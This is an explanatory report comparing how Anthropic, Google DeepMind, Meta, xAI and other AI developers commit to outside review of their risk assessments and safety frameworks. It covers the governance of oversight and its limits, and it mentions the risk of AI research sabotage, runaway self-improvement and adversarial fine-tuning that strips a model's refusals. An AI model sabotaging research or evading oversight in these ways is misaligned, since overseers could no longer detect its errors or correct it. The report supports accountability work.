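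Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, gives two ways to cross the line. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate. The usual rate here means both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
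2. The automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
3. If the trend continued, progress would probably speed up even further.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and become three times as efficient with it, which is a ninefold increase in effective scale. A year at double the rate would then need an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not the 18-fold increase a reader might expect.

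In July Anthropic also ruled out a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays the same or slows because of something else, such as a shortage of chips. Anthropic would not count this as a dramatic acceleration, because it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and reasons that the pace may well remain steady if the two effects continue to cancel out. This is a sensible way to define runaway self-improvement, but a strange condition for outside review. AI could be doing a large share of the company's research, creating opportunities for undetected errors or sabotage, and Anthropic would still not have to show its risk assessment to anyone.

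The definition also does not mention biology. If Anthropic found that a model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new pathogen worse than the one that caused COVID-19, it would probably redact much of the relevant section, since public safety is one of its stated reasons for redaction. But it would not have to commission a review unless it also had a model over the threshold for automated research.

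A report is "significantly redacted" if the missing information would matter so much to a reasonable outside safety researcher that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with the conclusions. Anthropic presumably thinks that outsiders can review a report themselves if they can read nearly all of it. This gives the company a good incentive to redact less. But a report without significant redactions can still lack evidence that its authors chose not to include or never had, and readers of the public version would have no way of noticing.

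Different people decide whether each condition is met. Anthropic determines whether a model is highly capable and states its conclusion in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the RSP, approve that report. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust decides whether the redactions are significant, and the wording suggests that any one of them can decide that they are. The Trust could therefore overrule management on redactions from the start, but in version 3.0 this mattered only if management had already declared a model highly capable.

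Williams and Freund report that Anthropic worried its old policy created a perverse incentive, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. The new trigger for review creates a milder form of the same problem, because the people who decide whether to declare a model highly capable would face closer scrutiny if they did.

Anthropic seems to promise more in a table of its plans in the RSP. For models over the automated research threshold, the table lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one disinterested party, without mentioning redactions. According to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

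### The Trust's power to ask

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, made the most important improvement since the rewrite. Anthropic must now arrange an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, even if the model is not highly capable and the report has no significant redactions. The Trust could, for example, ask for a review of the biology section alone.

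The same version gave the Trust a veto over reviewers. Under version 3.0, Anthropic chose reviewers "in consultation with" its board and the Trust, and could have appointed one over the Trust's objections. It now needs the Trust's approval, although the Trust cannot appoint a reviewer Anthropic has not selected. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on its models, tests and safeguards, which should help the Trust judge when a review would be worthwhile.

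This power has several limits. A review requested by the Trust can be private, so the public might never hear of it. The Trust does not have to request reviews on a schedule or explain why it has not requested one. The power also covers only Risk Reports. Between those reports, Anthropic publishes separate analyses of individual models that are much riskier than earlier ones, and these do not require outside review.

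### How a review would run

Anthropic has to select reviewers with significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities, including how such tests can mislead. The reviewers should have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic should not pick a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. These rules are much more specific than anything in OpenAI's framework, though the word "entirely" allows a reviewer that gets most of its income from AI developers.

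Under the timetable, outside review comes after Anthropic has settled its plans for development and release. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report on 1 March and send it to the board and the Trust the next day, Anthropic has until 9 March to give it to the reviewers and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, by 8 April. By then, the public will probably have been using most of the models in the report for weeks or months. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

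Reviewers receive a private version of the report. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, and may not hold back material merely because it is sensitive. Anthropic also expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, but it does not promise them access to the models, underlying data or staff.

In July Anthropic clarified that it could divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each section went to at least one of them. This should help with expertise, as few organisations know both virology and the behaviour of AI agents. But perhaps nobody outside the company will see the whole argument. A biologist might accept another section's claim that theft of the weights is unlikely without having seen the evidence for it.

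The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and how rigorous its analysis is, and they say where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also tell readers, without revealing the redacted material, whether they accept the stated reasons for redacting it and whether it matters to any of their disagreements. This is useful because the public cannot otherwise tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a weak argument.

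The promise gives reviewers broad freedom to publish. They must keep confidential information, such as a model's size and cost, to themselves, but may publish anything else, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review. The promise is weak on consequences, however, because the RSP would not require Anthropic to withdraw a model, change its safeguards or even reply if a reviewer concluded that the risk was much higher than the company had claimed.

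Anthropic has slightly loosened its 2024 consultation clause. It originally promised to solicit input, but now says it "will usually" seek feedback from trusted outsiders while preparing a Risk Report.

### The Risk Reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic published its first Risk Report together with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. Anthropic judged the model far from able to fully automate research and development, so it was not highly capable in the RSP's sense. The report contained redactions, including an entire appendix, but redactions alone could not trigger a review, and the Trust did not yet have the power to ask for one. Anthropic said that its current models did not require outside review and that it was running pilots.

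Anthropic had been less confident about a lower threshold. Under the previous version, it had to prepare a special case for safety if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February it announced that Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The old policy did not require outside review at that threshold either, but when Anthropic wrote a trigger for review two weeks later, it chose the much higher of its two existing thresholds for AI research. Judging by its own account of the Opus 4.6 assessment, outside judgement would have been more useful at the lower one.

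METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, though Anthropic had no obligation to arrange a review. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered more powerful models, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and the public version again had redactions. Anthropic evidently did not think it had crossed the threshold for automated research, so the two conditions did not apply, and only the Trust could still require an outside review. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the Trust could demand one but had not done so. Mowshowitz made the same observation in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

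The Trust had some reason to ask. As the title of Constantin's article indicates, Anthropic disclosed in the report that filters against bioweapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. A reviewer working only from the February report might not have found the problem, but once Anthropic had found a significant error in its first report, the Trust could reasonably have wanted a second opinion on the next one. It may also have known that METR would review parts of the report anyway.

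METR reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report in two stages. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is a fairly brief assessment. On 5 November METR published a review of the section on automated research, for which it had much more access.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". If this is the threshold for counting a model as highly capable, a review of the August report may have been required, depending on how much the redactions mattered. In that case, METR's work on two sections would not have been enough, because a full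 review must also cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

A dispute like this is almost unavoidable under the present rule, because the company's own reading of an ambiguous threshold determines whether outsiders must check that reading. METR could challenge Anthropic's judgement only because the company had voluntarily given it access.

These voluntary reviews also took place on different terms from the ones in the RSP. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review and redact any part of it, whereas reviewers in the formal process may publish anything that is not confidential. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. For the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could tell readers that it had done so. A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*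 (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The formal process also allows for confidentiality, so it might have produced a similar result.

None of the three reviews appeared within 30 days of its Risk Report. METR published the first about ten weeks after the February report, and the other two about nine and twelve weeks after Constantin's article on the August report. The 30-day target did not apply to these reviews, and METR may have received its private copies late, but the delays suggest 30 days is optimistic for careful work.

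The next Risk Report is due by about mid-February 2027, and Anthropic may have less discretion over it. On 19 November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. The same article covers criticism of the company for racing towards AI that can build itself, so the activated part may well be the one on automated research. If Anthropic has declared the automated research threshold crossed, it will have to submit the next report to a full outside review unless it publishes nearly everything that matters.

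Anthropic's promises outside the RSP have gone further than those in it. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. These commitments do not depend on whether a model is highly capable. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law should require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, and said he hoped to formalise the voluntary steps over time. Until Anthropic writes these commitments into the RSP, it can withdraw them without the board vote, consultation with the Trust and public log that changes to the RSP require.

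### The annual compliance review

Anthropic's other promise has hardly changed since 2024. The company will commission a third party "on approximately an annual basis" to assess whether it has kept to the RSP's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes".

This promise is the less conditional of the two because it depends on a schedule rather than on anyone's opinion of a model. In most other respects, Anthropic has left it much vaguer than the other.

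| Question | Review of a Risk Report (version 3.4) | Compliance review (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Organisations that Anthropic selects and the Trust approves | A third party that Anthropic commissions |
| What do they review? | The evidence, reasoning, conclusions and redactions | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments |
| What access do they get? | A private version of the report and answers to some questions | Unstated |
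| What triggers the review? | A highly capable model and significant redactions together, or a request from the Trust | The passing of roughly a year |
| Who publishes the findings? | The reviewer, unless the Trust has asked for a private review | Unstated |
| What follows from a bad finding? | Unstated | Unstated |

The conflict-of-interest rules and the Trust's veto cover reviewers of Risk Reports but not the compliance reviewer, so Anthropic could give the compliance review to a firm with which it does other business.

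Two reviews should have taken place by now, one around October 2025 and another around October 2026, but there is no public sign of either. Up to May 2026, Anthropic's page on RSP developments recorded fairly small matters, such as a revised policy on how staff can report violations, but no third-party compliance review. An article in December 2025 mentioned an "RSP review with METR". This could refer to a compliance review, but it could just as easily refer to METR's review of a report on sabotage risk, which was not one.

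Anthropic never promised to publish the findings, so it may have commissioned both reviews and kept them private, which the wording would allow. But it has publicised METR's reviews, including the critical ones, and published its own list of shortfalls in 2024, so its silence about these two is a little surprising. There is reason to doubt that the reviews happened on schedule, but not enough evidence to conclude that Anthropic broke its promise.

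The new embedded evaluators might eventually do this work. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and said that people with an employee's access could verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". The announcement also said that many of the details were still to be worked out, and it did not connect the partnership with the annual review.

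### A missed deadline?

Such a review could settle disputes like one from April 2026, when critics claimed that Anthropic had missed a deadline under the RSP for publishing information about its model Claude Mythos Preview. The policy then in force set only one deadline for an individual model. Once Anthropic determined that it was using a model internally that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model affected its latest Risk Report.

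The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model meets the definition. Outsiders can see when the company published its analysis and may be able to find out when staff began using the model, but they cannot see when, or whether, anyone made that determination. If staff had used a model for six weeks before the company decided that it posed significant new risks, Anthropic could publish 30 days after that decision and still be on time.

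A compliance reviewer with access to internal records could quickly establish the date of the determination. Judging whether Anthropic should have made it sooner would be harder. The RSP gives one firm criterion: the definition always includes a model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A reviewer could look for evidence of such use in the company's logs. Beyond that, the judgment depends on how dangerous the model was, and Anthropic could fairly object that the compliance review does not cover such matters of substance. The reviewer might then have to report that Anthropic had met the deadline even if it had been slow to recognise the risk.

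No outside finding on the claim appears to be public. In May Anthropic narrowed the rules for these analyses. The 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of an internal model now applies only if the model's new risks concern misalignment in high-stakes settings or automated research. If the model's only new danger were that it could help someone make a biological weapon, the deadline would not apply.

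## What have Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers promised?

The other leading developers have promised less outside review than OpenAI did in 2023 or Anthropic in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company decide when outsiders take part, as did Meta's when METR compared the published frameworks in December 2025. At that time, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia gave outsiders little or no role in holding them to their own rules. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, did promise an outside review every year, but only of the framework itself.

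Much of the wording about outsiders in these frameworks resembles two joint pledges that companies made, one at the White House in 2023 and the other at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### Two joint pledges

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first was to red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to get a model to do something harmful. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the pledge, commits the companies to test for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers such as biological and cyber threats. This testing had to include "drawing on independent domain experts" for all major public releases of new models within scope. Models were in scope if they were more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of mid-2023, so the commitment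 soon covered every new frontier model.

On timing, this pledge was firmer than most of the safety frameworks that followed. A company could not skip the experts for a major release, even if it felt sure of the result or the launch was a week away. But the pledge set no minimum for the number of experts, their time or their access, and did not require anyone to publish what they found. A company could have satisfied it with as little as one afternoon of a virologist's time. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

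According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the commitments remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" replace them. Under that wording, they did not lapse when the administration that obtained them left office, though no regulator was responsible for enforcing them.

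The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are much broader. They led many signatories, including xAI, to write safety frameworks. But they leave companies far more choice about involving outsiders. Under the text in the policy archive ETO AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies' risk assessments should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate, such as by independent third-party evaluators", home governments and other bodies those governments approve.

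A company therefore has to consider outside test results but does not have to obtain any. If nobody outside has tested a model, the company can argue that no outside test was appropriate. The companies should also define their risk thresholds "with input from trusted actors", but the text mostly lets each company decide whom to trust.

Another clause calls for companies to explain how, "if at all", outside actors such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of models, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it. This is the most relevant clause for compliance reviews, but a company can satisfy it by writing that no outsider is involved. That answer would still be useful because the public would know that no outsider was checking the company's compliance.

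Companies can also keep a lot of this information private. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* describes an exception for information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. In those cases, companies should still give more detail to trusted actors such as governments. The article also lists external red-teaming among the practices the signatories affirmed, but without the White House pledge's rule that it should happen for every major release.

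A company that signed both pledges has to bring in outside experts to attack a major new model, but it can decide for itself whether any outsider looks at its thresholds, risk assessment or record of compliance. The White House accord of September 2026 uses stronger language. According to Anthropic, its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024 to 2026

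Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. The framework is built around "critical capability levels", the company's name for capability thresholds. Google DeepMind listed involving external parties "where appropriate" as one of the framework's core components. Under future work, it said it would "explore how to appropriately involve independent third parties" in assessing and mitigating risks.

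This was only a promise to consider outside review, and Google could have kept it without arranging any. But it focused on the right thing to review, the risk assessment, because a third party involved in that would see how Google reasoned from its test results to a decision. It was also the only passage in the document that described the outsiders as independent.

Google dropped the sentence from version 2.0 and did not report there what its exploration had found. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that February, says instead that the company "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise for a further signal of how close a model is to a critical level. These evaluators would add a measurement to Google's own but would not check what Google concluded from it.

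Google did consult outsiders about the text of version 2.0, and it thanked seven organisations for their input, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now UK AISI). This may have improved the framework, but it was feedback on a draft, and readers cannot tell what the organisations advised or whether Google followed it.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 23 September that it was still the newest edition Google listed. None of the six entries in its change log, which include lower warning thresholds and stronger security, adds a requirement for outside review. Version 3.1 also drops the earlier sentence about additional external evaluators. Google now writes that "where appropriate, we may engage relevant external actors,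 including governments", to inform how it develops and releases models. This wording lets Google decide whether engagement is appropriate and doesn't commit it to engaging anyone even when it is.

Google also says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". It added "required" in version 3.0 of the framework, in September 2025, presumably because European and Californian rules on frontier AI were emerging. The new wording allows for a legal duty to use outsiders but does not create one.

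Under Google's framework, the company may involve outside experts when it first assesses a model, but the framework gives them no part in deciding whether the safety case is convincing. Suppose a new Gemini model reaches the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is set slightly below the critical level. Google will then assess how close the model is to the critical level, "involving internal and external experts as needed". If the model has reached that level, staff develop and test safeguards, then write up the remaining risk together with a safety case. An "appropriate governance function" inside Google then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

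Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it may factor in what rival models can do. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for any single release, but Google has a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion. If two companies both reasoned this way, each could use the other's weak safeguards to excuse its own. An outside reviewer with no stake in the launch would be better placed to notice this.

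Outsiders would also find it hard to tell from public information whether a model has reached the threshold for automated AI research. Google may decide this using evidence about its own pace of progress, and most of that evidence is not public. The threshold has also become less precise. In version 2.0, Google gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of what would count. Version 3.1 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

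Whether Google informs governments also depends on its own judgement. Google aims to share information with the authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Under this clause, Google would have no reason to tell anyone if it believed its safeguards had dealt with the risk, even if it was wrong.

Google has promised to assess at least once a year whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and to have its corporate governance bodies review the result. This resembles the yearly self-assessment in OpenAI's framework for regulators. Google has not promised to have an outsider carry out the assessment or to publish the findings.

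A compliance reviewer would also have fewer fixed criteria to check than in 2024. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.1 instead requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have become more capable in a way that Google believes could undermine its case for safety. The first-release rule is clear and probably more useful than the old target, but the rule for later versions is much harder to check because it depends on what Google believed at the time.

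Google also now says less about who makes these decisions. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could approve response plans, and assigned one of them, the AGI Safety Council, to periodically review the framework's implementation. The governance section of version 3.1 is one short paragraph about a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", and it names no committee. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new warning thresholds and stronger security. It also called this section thin and criticised the "limited external accountability", and both criticisms seem fair from the text.

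### The unnamed testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google has sometimes done less than outsiders expected and sometimes much more than its framework requires. The clearest shortfall came with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released to the public in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers report on a model's tests and limitations.

The campaign group PauseAI compiled a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the model an "experimental" release. On 9 April, Google did not answer direct questions from *Fortune* about whether UK AISI had taken part in the testing. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model internally before release. Google published a model card on 16 April with the next version, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, but the card did not mention external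 testing. On 28 April, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not name them.

PauseAI is a critic of Google and chose which events to include, but the dates and statements are specific enough that Google could have disputed them if they were wrong. They don't show whether outsiders tested the model before the public could use it. Google may have had outside testers from the start and left them out of the first model card, or it may have brought them in later.

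Google probably did not break its own framework. Version 2.0, then in force, said only that the company "may" use external evaluators, and it set no deadline for a model card. It required an internal body to approve a safety case, but only for models that had reached a critical level, and only before "general availability", which Google defined as a public release intended for production use. An experimental release would arguably not have counted.

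The White House pledge is harder to reconcile with these events. Google had promised to draw on independent experts for all major public releases in scope, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more capable than the models of mid-2023. Google could argue that the experimental release in March was not a major one, but this defence would be weak if PauseAI is right that the Preview version released in April was essentially the same model.

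Version 3.1 has since narrowed this gap by requiring Google to assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment of any kind. Low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, are exempt, but that exception would be difficult to apply to a product that anyone could open in a browser. The rule still concerns Google's own assessment, so it would not have resolved *Fortune*'s question about UK AISI.

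Later in 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) recorded that Google's outside testers included civil society and commercial organisations, which Google chose for their expertise but did not name. They examined autonomous systems, cybersecurity, societal risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They had at most "black-box" access, meaning they could send the model questions and read its answers but could not look inside it.

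They had this access to the Preview version labelled 05-06. The label appears to be a date, which would mean they tested a version from about six weeks after the first public release. Their findings could have influenced later updates, but not the decision to release the model publicly in March. Other outsiders may have tested earlier versions with less access.

Google has been more open about recent models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. By October 2026, its reports regularly covered outside testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has an overview of "Independent External Safety Testing" and a section with the same heading in each of the chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These sections are about a page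 each, while Google's own assessment of the threshold for manipulation takes up eleven pages.

The assessments of Google's thresholds for loss of control have no section with that heading, and neither does the part of the report on automated AI research. In that part, Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research and says that humans remain involved even as AI takes over some components. That conclusion depends heavily on internal evidence and judgement. A second opinion would be valuable, because METR disagreed with Anthropic over a very similar question after gaining access to Anthropic's records. Google has accepted some scrutiny of this kind, as one of the four companies that gave METR non-public information for its risk report in early 2026.

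Version 3.1 of the framework does not require any of this work, so Google could stop naming its testers, or stop using them, without revising it.

### Meta and xAI

Meta described the framework it had in December 2025 as its first iteration, so there is no older promise to compare it with. According to the extracts in METR's comparison, Meta's risk assessments involve "internal and, where appropriate, external experts from various disciplines", with examples that include engineering, product management, legal and policy. Meta could therefore follow the text by consulting an outside lawyer but no outside biologist, or no outside experts at all.

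The experts also make no decisions. The research or product team, joined by other reviewers "as needed", reviews the assessment of remaining risk. A leadership team then asks for more testing, requires better safeguards or approves the release. Meta did not promise that an outside expert's objection would reach that team, whereas OpenAI promises to include any expert opinion in the analysis its decision-makers receive.

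Outside expertise could make a large difference to Meta's thresholds in particular. Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios and it cannot mitigate the risk. One scenario is a small group with low or moderate skills becoming able to carry out complex laboratory work with biological agents. To apply the threshold, Meta has to judge what such a group could do with the model and what it could do without it, using search engines, textbooks and other companies' models. A biosecurity specialist and a product manager could easily disagree about the second question. If Meta overestimates what the group could do without the model, it could place a dangerous model below the threshold because the model appears to add nothing new.

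Mistakes would be particularly harmful if Meta published a model's weights, as it often has. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter after release if a tester finds a problem, but no company can take back weights that outsiders have downloaded. This is a good argument for requiring outside review before weights are published, but Meta's framework left outside involvement optional whether or not the company planned to publish them.

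xAI gave outsiders an even smaller part in the passages on accountability that METR collected. The company assigns "risk owners" among its staff. If it learns of an imminent and seriously harmful event, it "may notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies", provided it determines that this is warranted. It also "may" conduct a post-mortem afterwards. These are plans for an emergency. By the time the police hear from xAI, the model is already in use and something has gone badly wrong, so this clause cannot do the work of a review before release.

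xAI also tells its employees that they may raise concerns about imminent threats with government agencies and that it will protect whistleblowers. This could bring a problem to outside attention, but it depends on an employee who knows about the problem and is willing to take a personal risk.

In one respect, xAI's framework is better suited to auditing than most. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than other developers do. An auditor with a named test and a numerical limit can run the test and compare the scores without judging what counts as "meaningful" help to a novice. A benchmark may measure the wrong thing, and a company can train its model to do well on it, but those problems concern the framework's adequacy rather than xAI's compliance with it. Checking compliance would be fairly easy, which makes it more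 surprising that the accountability passages do not provide for anyone outside xAI to do it.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere and G42

Microsoft's framework is subject to the company's broader governance, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". This phrase does not promise outside review, because internal auditors are employees. They are independent in that they do not work for the managers whose decisions they check, and they often report to a board committee. They have good access to records and some protection from pressure, but their employer still profits from the release of the model. Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on release, and are also responsible for judging whether staff made a "good faith attempt" to find out what the model can do.

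Amazon's accountability provisions are entirely internal. The team that runs the tests reports any crossed threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision". Amazon also promises to publish information about its safety tests when it launches a frontier model.

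Nvidia relies on separate internal teams with the authority to intervene in development timelines and product launches. It also interviews engineers about early warning signs that formal tests might miss. The passages METR collected do not mention an outside compliance reviewer, who would want to conduct the same interviews.

At Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, the chief scientist has the final say on whether a product is ready. Customers may then run further tests, with Cohere's support, before they launch a system that uses it. A bank about to let a model handle its clients' data has good reason to test it thoroughly and can buy from another company if it fails. But the bank will test for risks to its business, such as leaks and errors. It has little reason to spend money finding out whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, and it would probably keep its results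 private.

Of these companies, only G42 firmly commits to an outside review on a schedule. Its framework provides for "an annual external review of the Framework" to ensure that the framework is adequate and to compare the company's practices with industry standards. The review does not depend on a release, a threshold being reached, or G42 deciding that a review is appropriate that year.

However, the review covers only whether the framework is adequate, not whether G42 follows it. A reviewer might conclude that G42's biological threshold matches the best practice in the industry without learning whether G42 had tested its latest model against it. An internal board is responsible for checking compliance, and it consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the general counsel and two other executives. The clause also does not specify who should carry out the outside review, or whether G42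 has to publish the results or act on them.

G42 also relies on outside evaluations of other organisations' models. It presumes that its own model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that an evaluation has placed definitively below that threshold. This saves a smaller developer from repeating expensive tests, but an error in someone else's evaluation could affect G42's decisions. The annual review would be a good time to check whether the shortcut is safe.

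| Developer | Date | Exact verb | Object of review | Trigger | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | May 2024 | "will also explore how to appropriately involve" | Risk assessment and mitigation | None | Unstated |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | "may engage" | Whatever Google asks about | Google's judgement ("where appropriate") | Unstated |
| Meta | In force December 2025 | "involves", with outsiders only "where appropriate" | Risk assessment | Meta's judgement | Unstated |
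| xAI | In force December 2025 | "may notify and cooperate with" | An imminent harmful event | xAI's judgement that it is warranted | Unstated |
| Microsoft | In force December 2025 | "is subject to" internal audit | The framework | Unstated | Unstated |
| Amazon | In force December 2025 | None for outsiders | Amazon reviews its own tests and safeguards | Before release | Amazon publishes information about its tests |
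| Nvidia | In force December 2025 | None for outsiders | Nvidia reviews its own models | Unstated | Unstated |
| Cohere | In force December 2025 | Customers "may have" further tests | The product they are buying | The customer's decision | Unstated |
| G42 | In force December 2025 | "will be conducted" | Adequacy of the framework | Every year | Unstated |

The entries, except Google's, are based on the provisions on accountability and updates that METR excerpted. Some of these companies may involve outside experts under other clauses, for example when they design or run tests. Some have probably changed their wording since, because California law now requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

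### What the comparisons measure

METR's comparison can easily give too favourable an impression of outside review. METR lists accountability as one of nine common elements and finds it in all twelve published frameworks, but its definition also covers internal oversight, protection for staff who raise concerns, and public disclosure. Amazon counts as having it because of reports to its own executives.

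As of December 2025, two of the twelve companies promised outside review on a regular schedule. Anthropic promised a review of its compliance with its procedures, and G42 promised a review of its framework's adequacy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Magic provided for outside testers or experts under conditions that each company would judge for itself. Magic, for example, wrote that its engineers would run certain evaluations "potentially in collaboration with external advisers". The other six, including the South Korean internet company Naver, did not commit to any outside review in their accountability provisions.

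The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses what companies do as well as what their frameworks say. The institute gathers evidence on each company from public documents and a questionnaire, sorts it into indicators, and has a panel of outside experts give letter grades. The indicator on external testing before release covers details on which companies with similar frameworks can differ: who the testers were, what they examined, how much access they had, who controlled publication and when the tests took place.

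In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI had the final say over which parts of testers' reports appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI came first for risk assessment in the following summer's index. A company can therefore lead its rivals on external testing and still control much of what the public learns from it.

Ratings of this kind depend on what companies choose to disclose. An evaluator under a strict confidentiality agreement may be more thorough than one named in a press release, but the panel can credit only work it knows about. When Google added a mention of external testers to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card in April 2025, it improved the evidence a panel would see, whether or not anyone had run a new test.

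## What happened when outsiders reviewed companies' risk assessments?

Outsiders have reviewed AI companies' risk assessments at least seven times since the summer of 2025, each time by agreement with the company. METR carried out most of these reviews. It generally agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but often found that the company's evidence did not fully support that conclusion. In November 2026, METR thought that Anthropic might already have crossed one of Anthropic's own warning thresholds. The reviews led companies to correct some mistakes, and an early one led OpenAI to change a test. In all the reviews except that one, the models were already in use by the time the reviewers reported.

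### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, whose weights anyone would be able to download. An attacker could then keep training the model, which might remove its refusals and teach it new skills. OpenAI would therefore have learned little about what a determined attacker could turn the model into by testing it as shipped.

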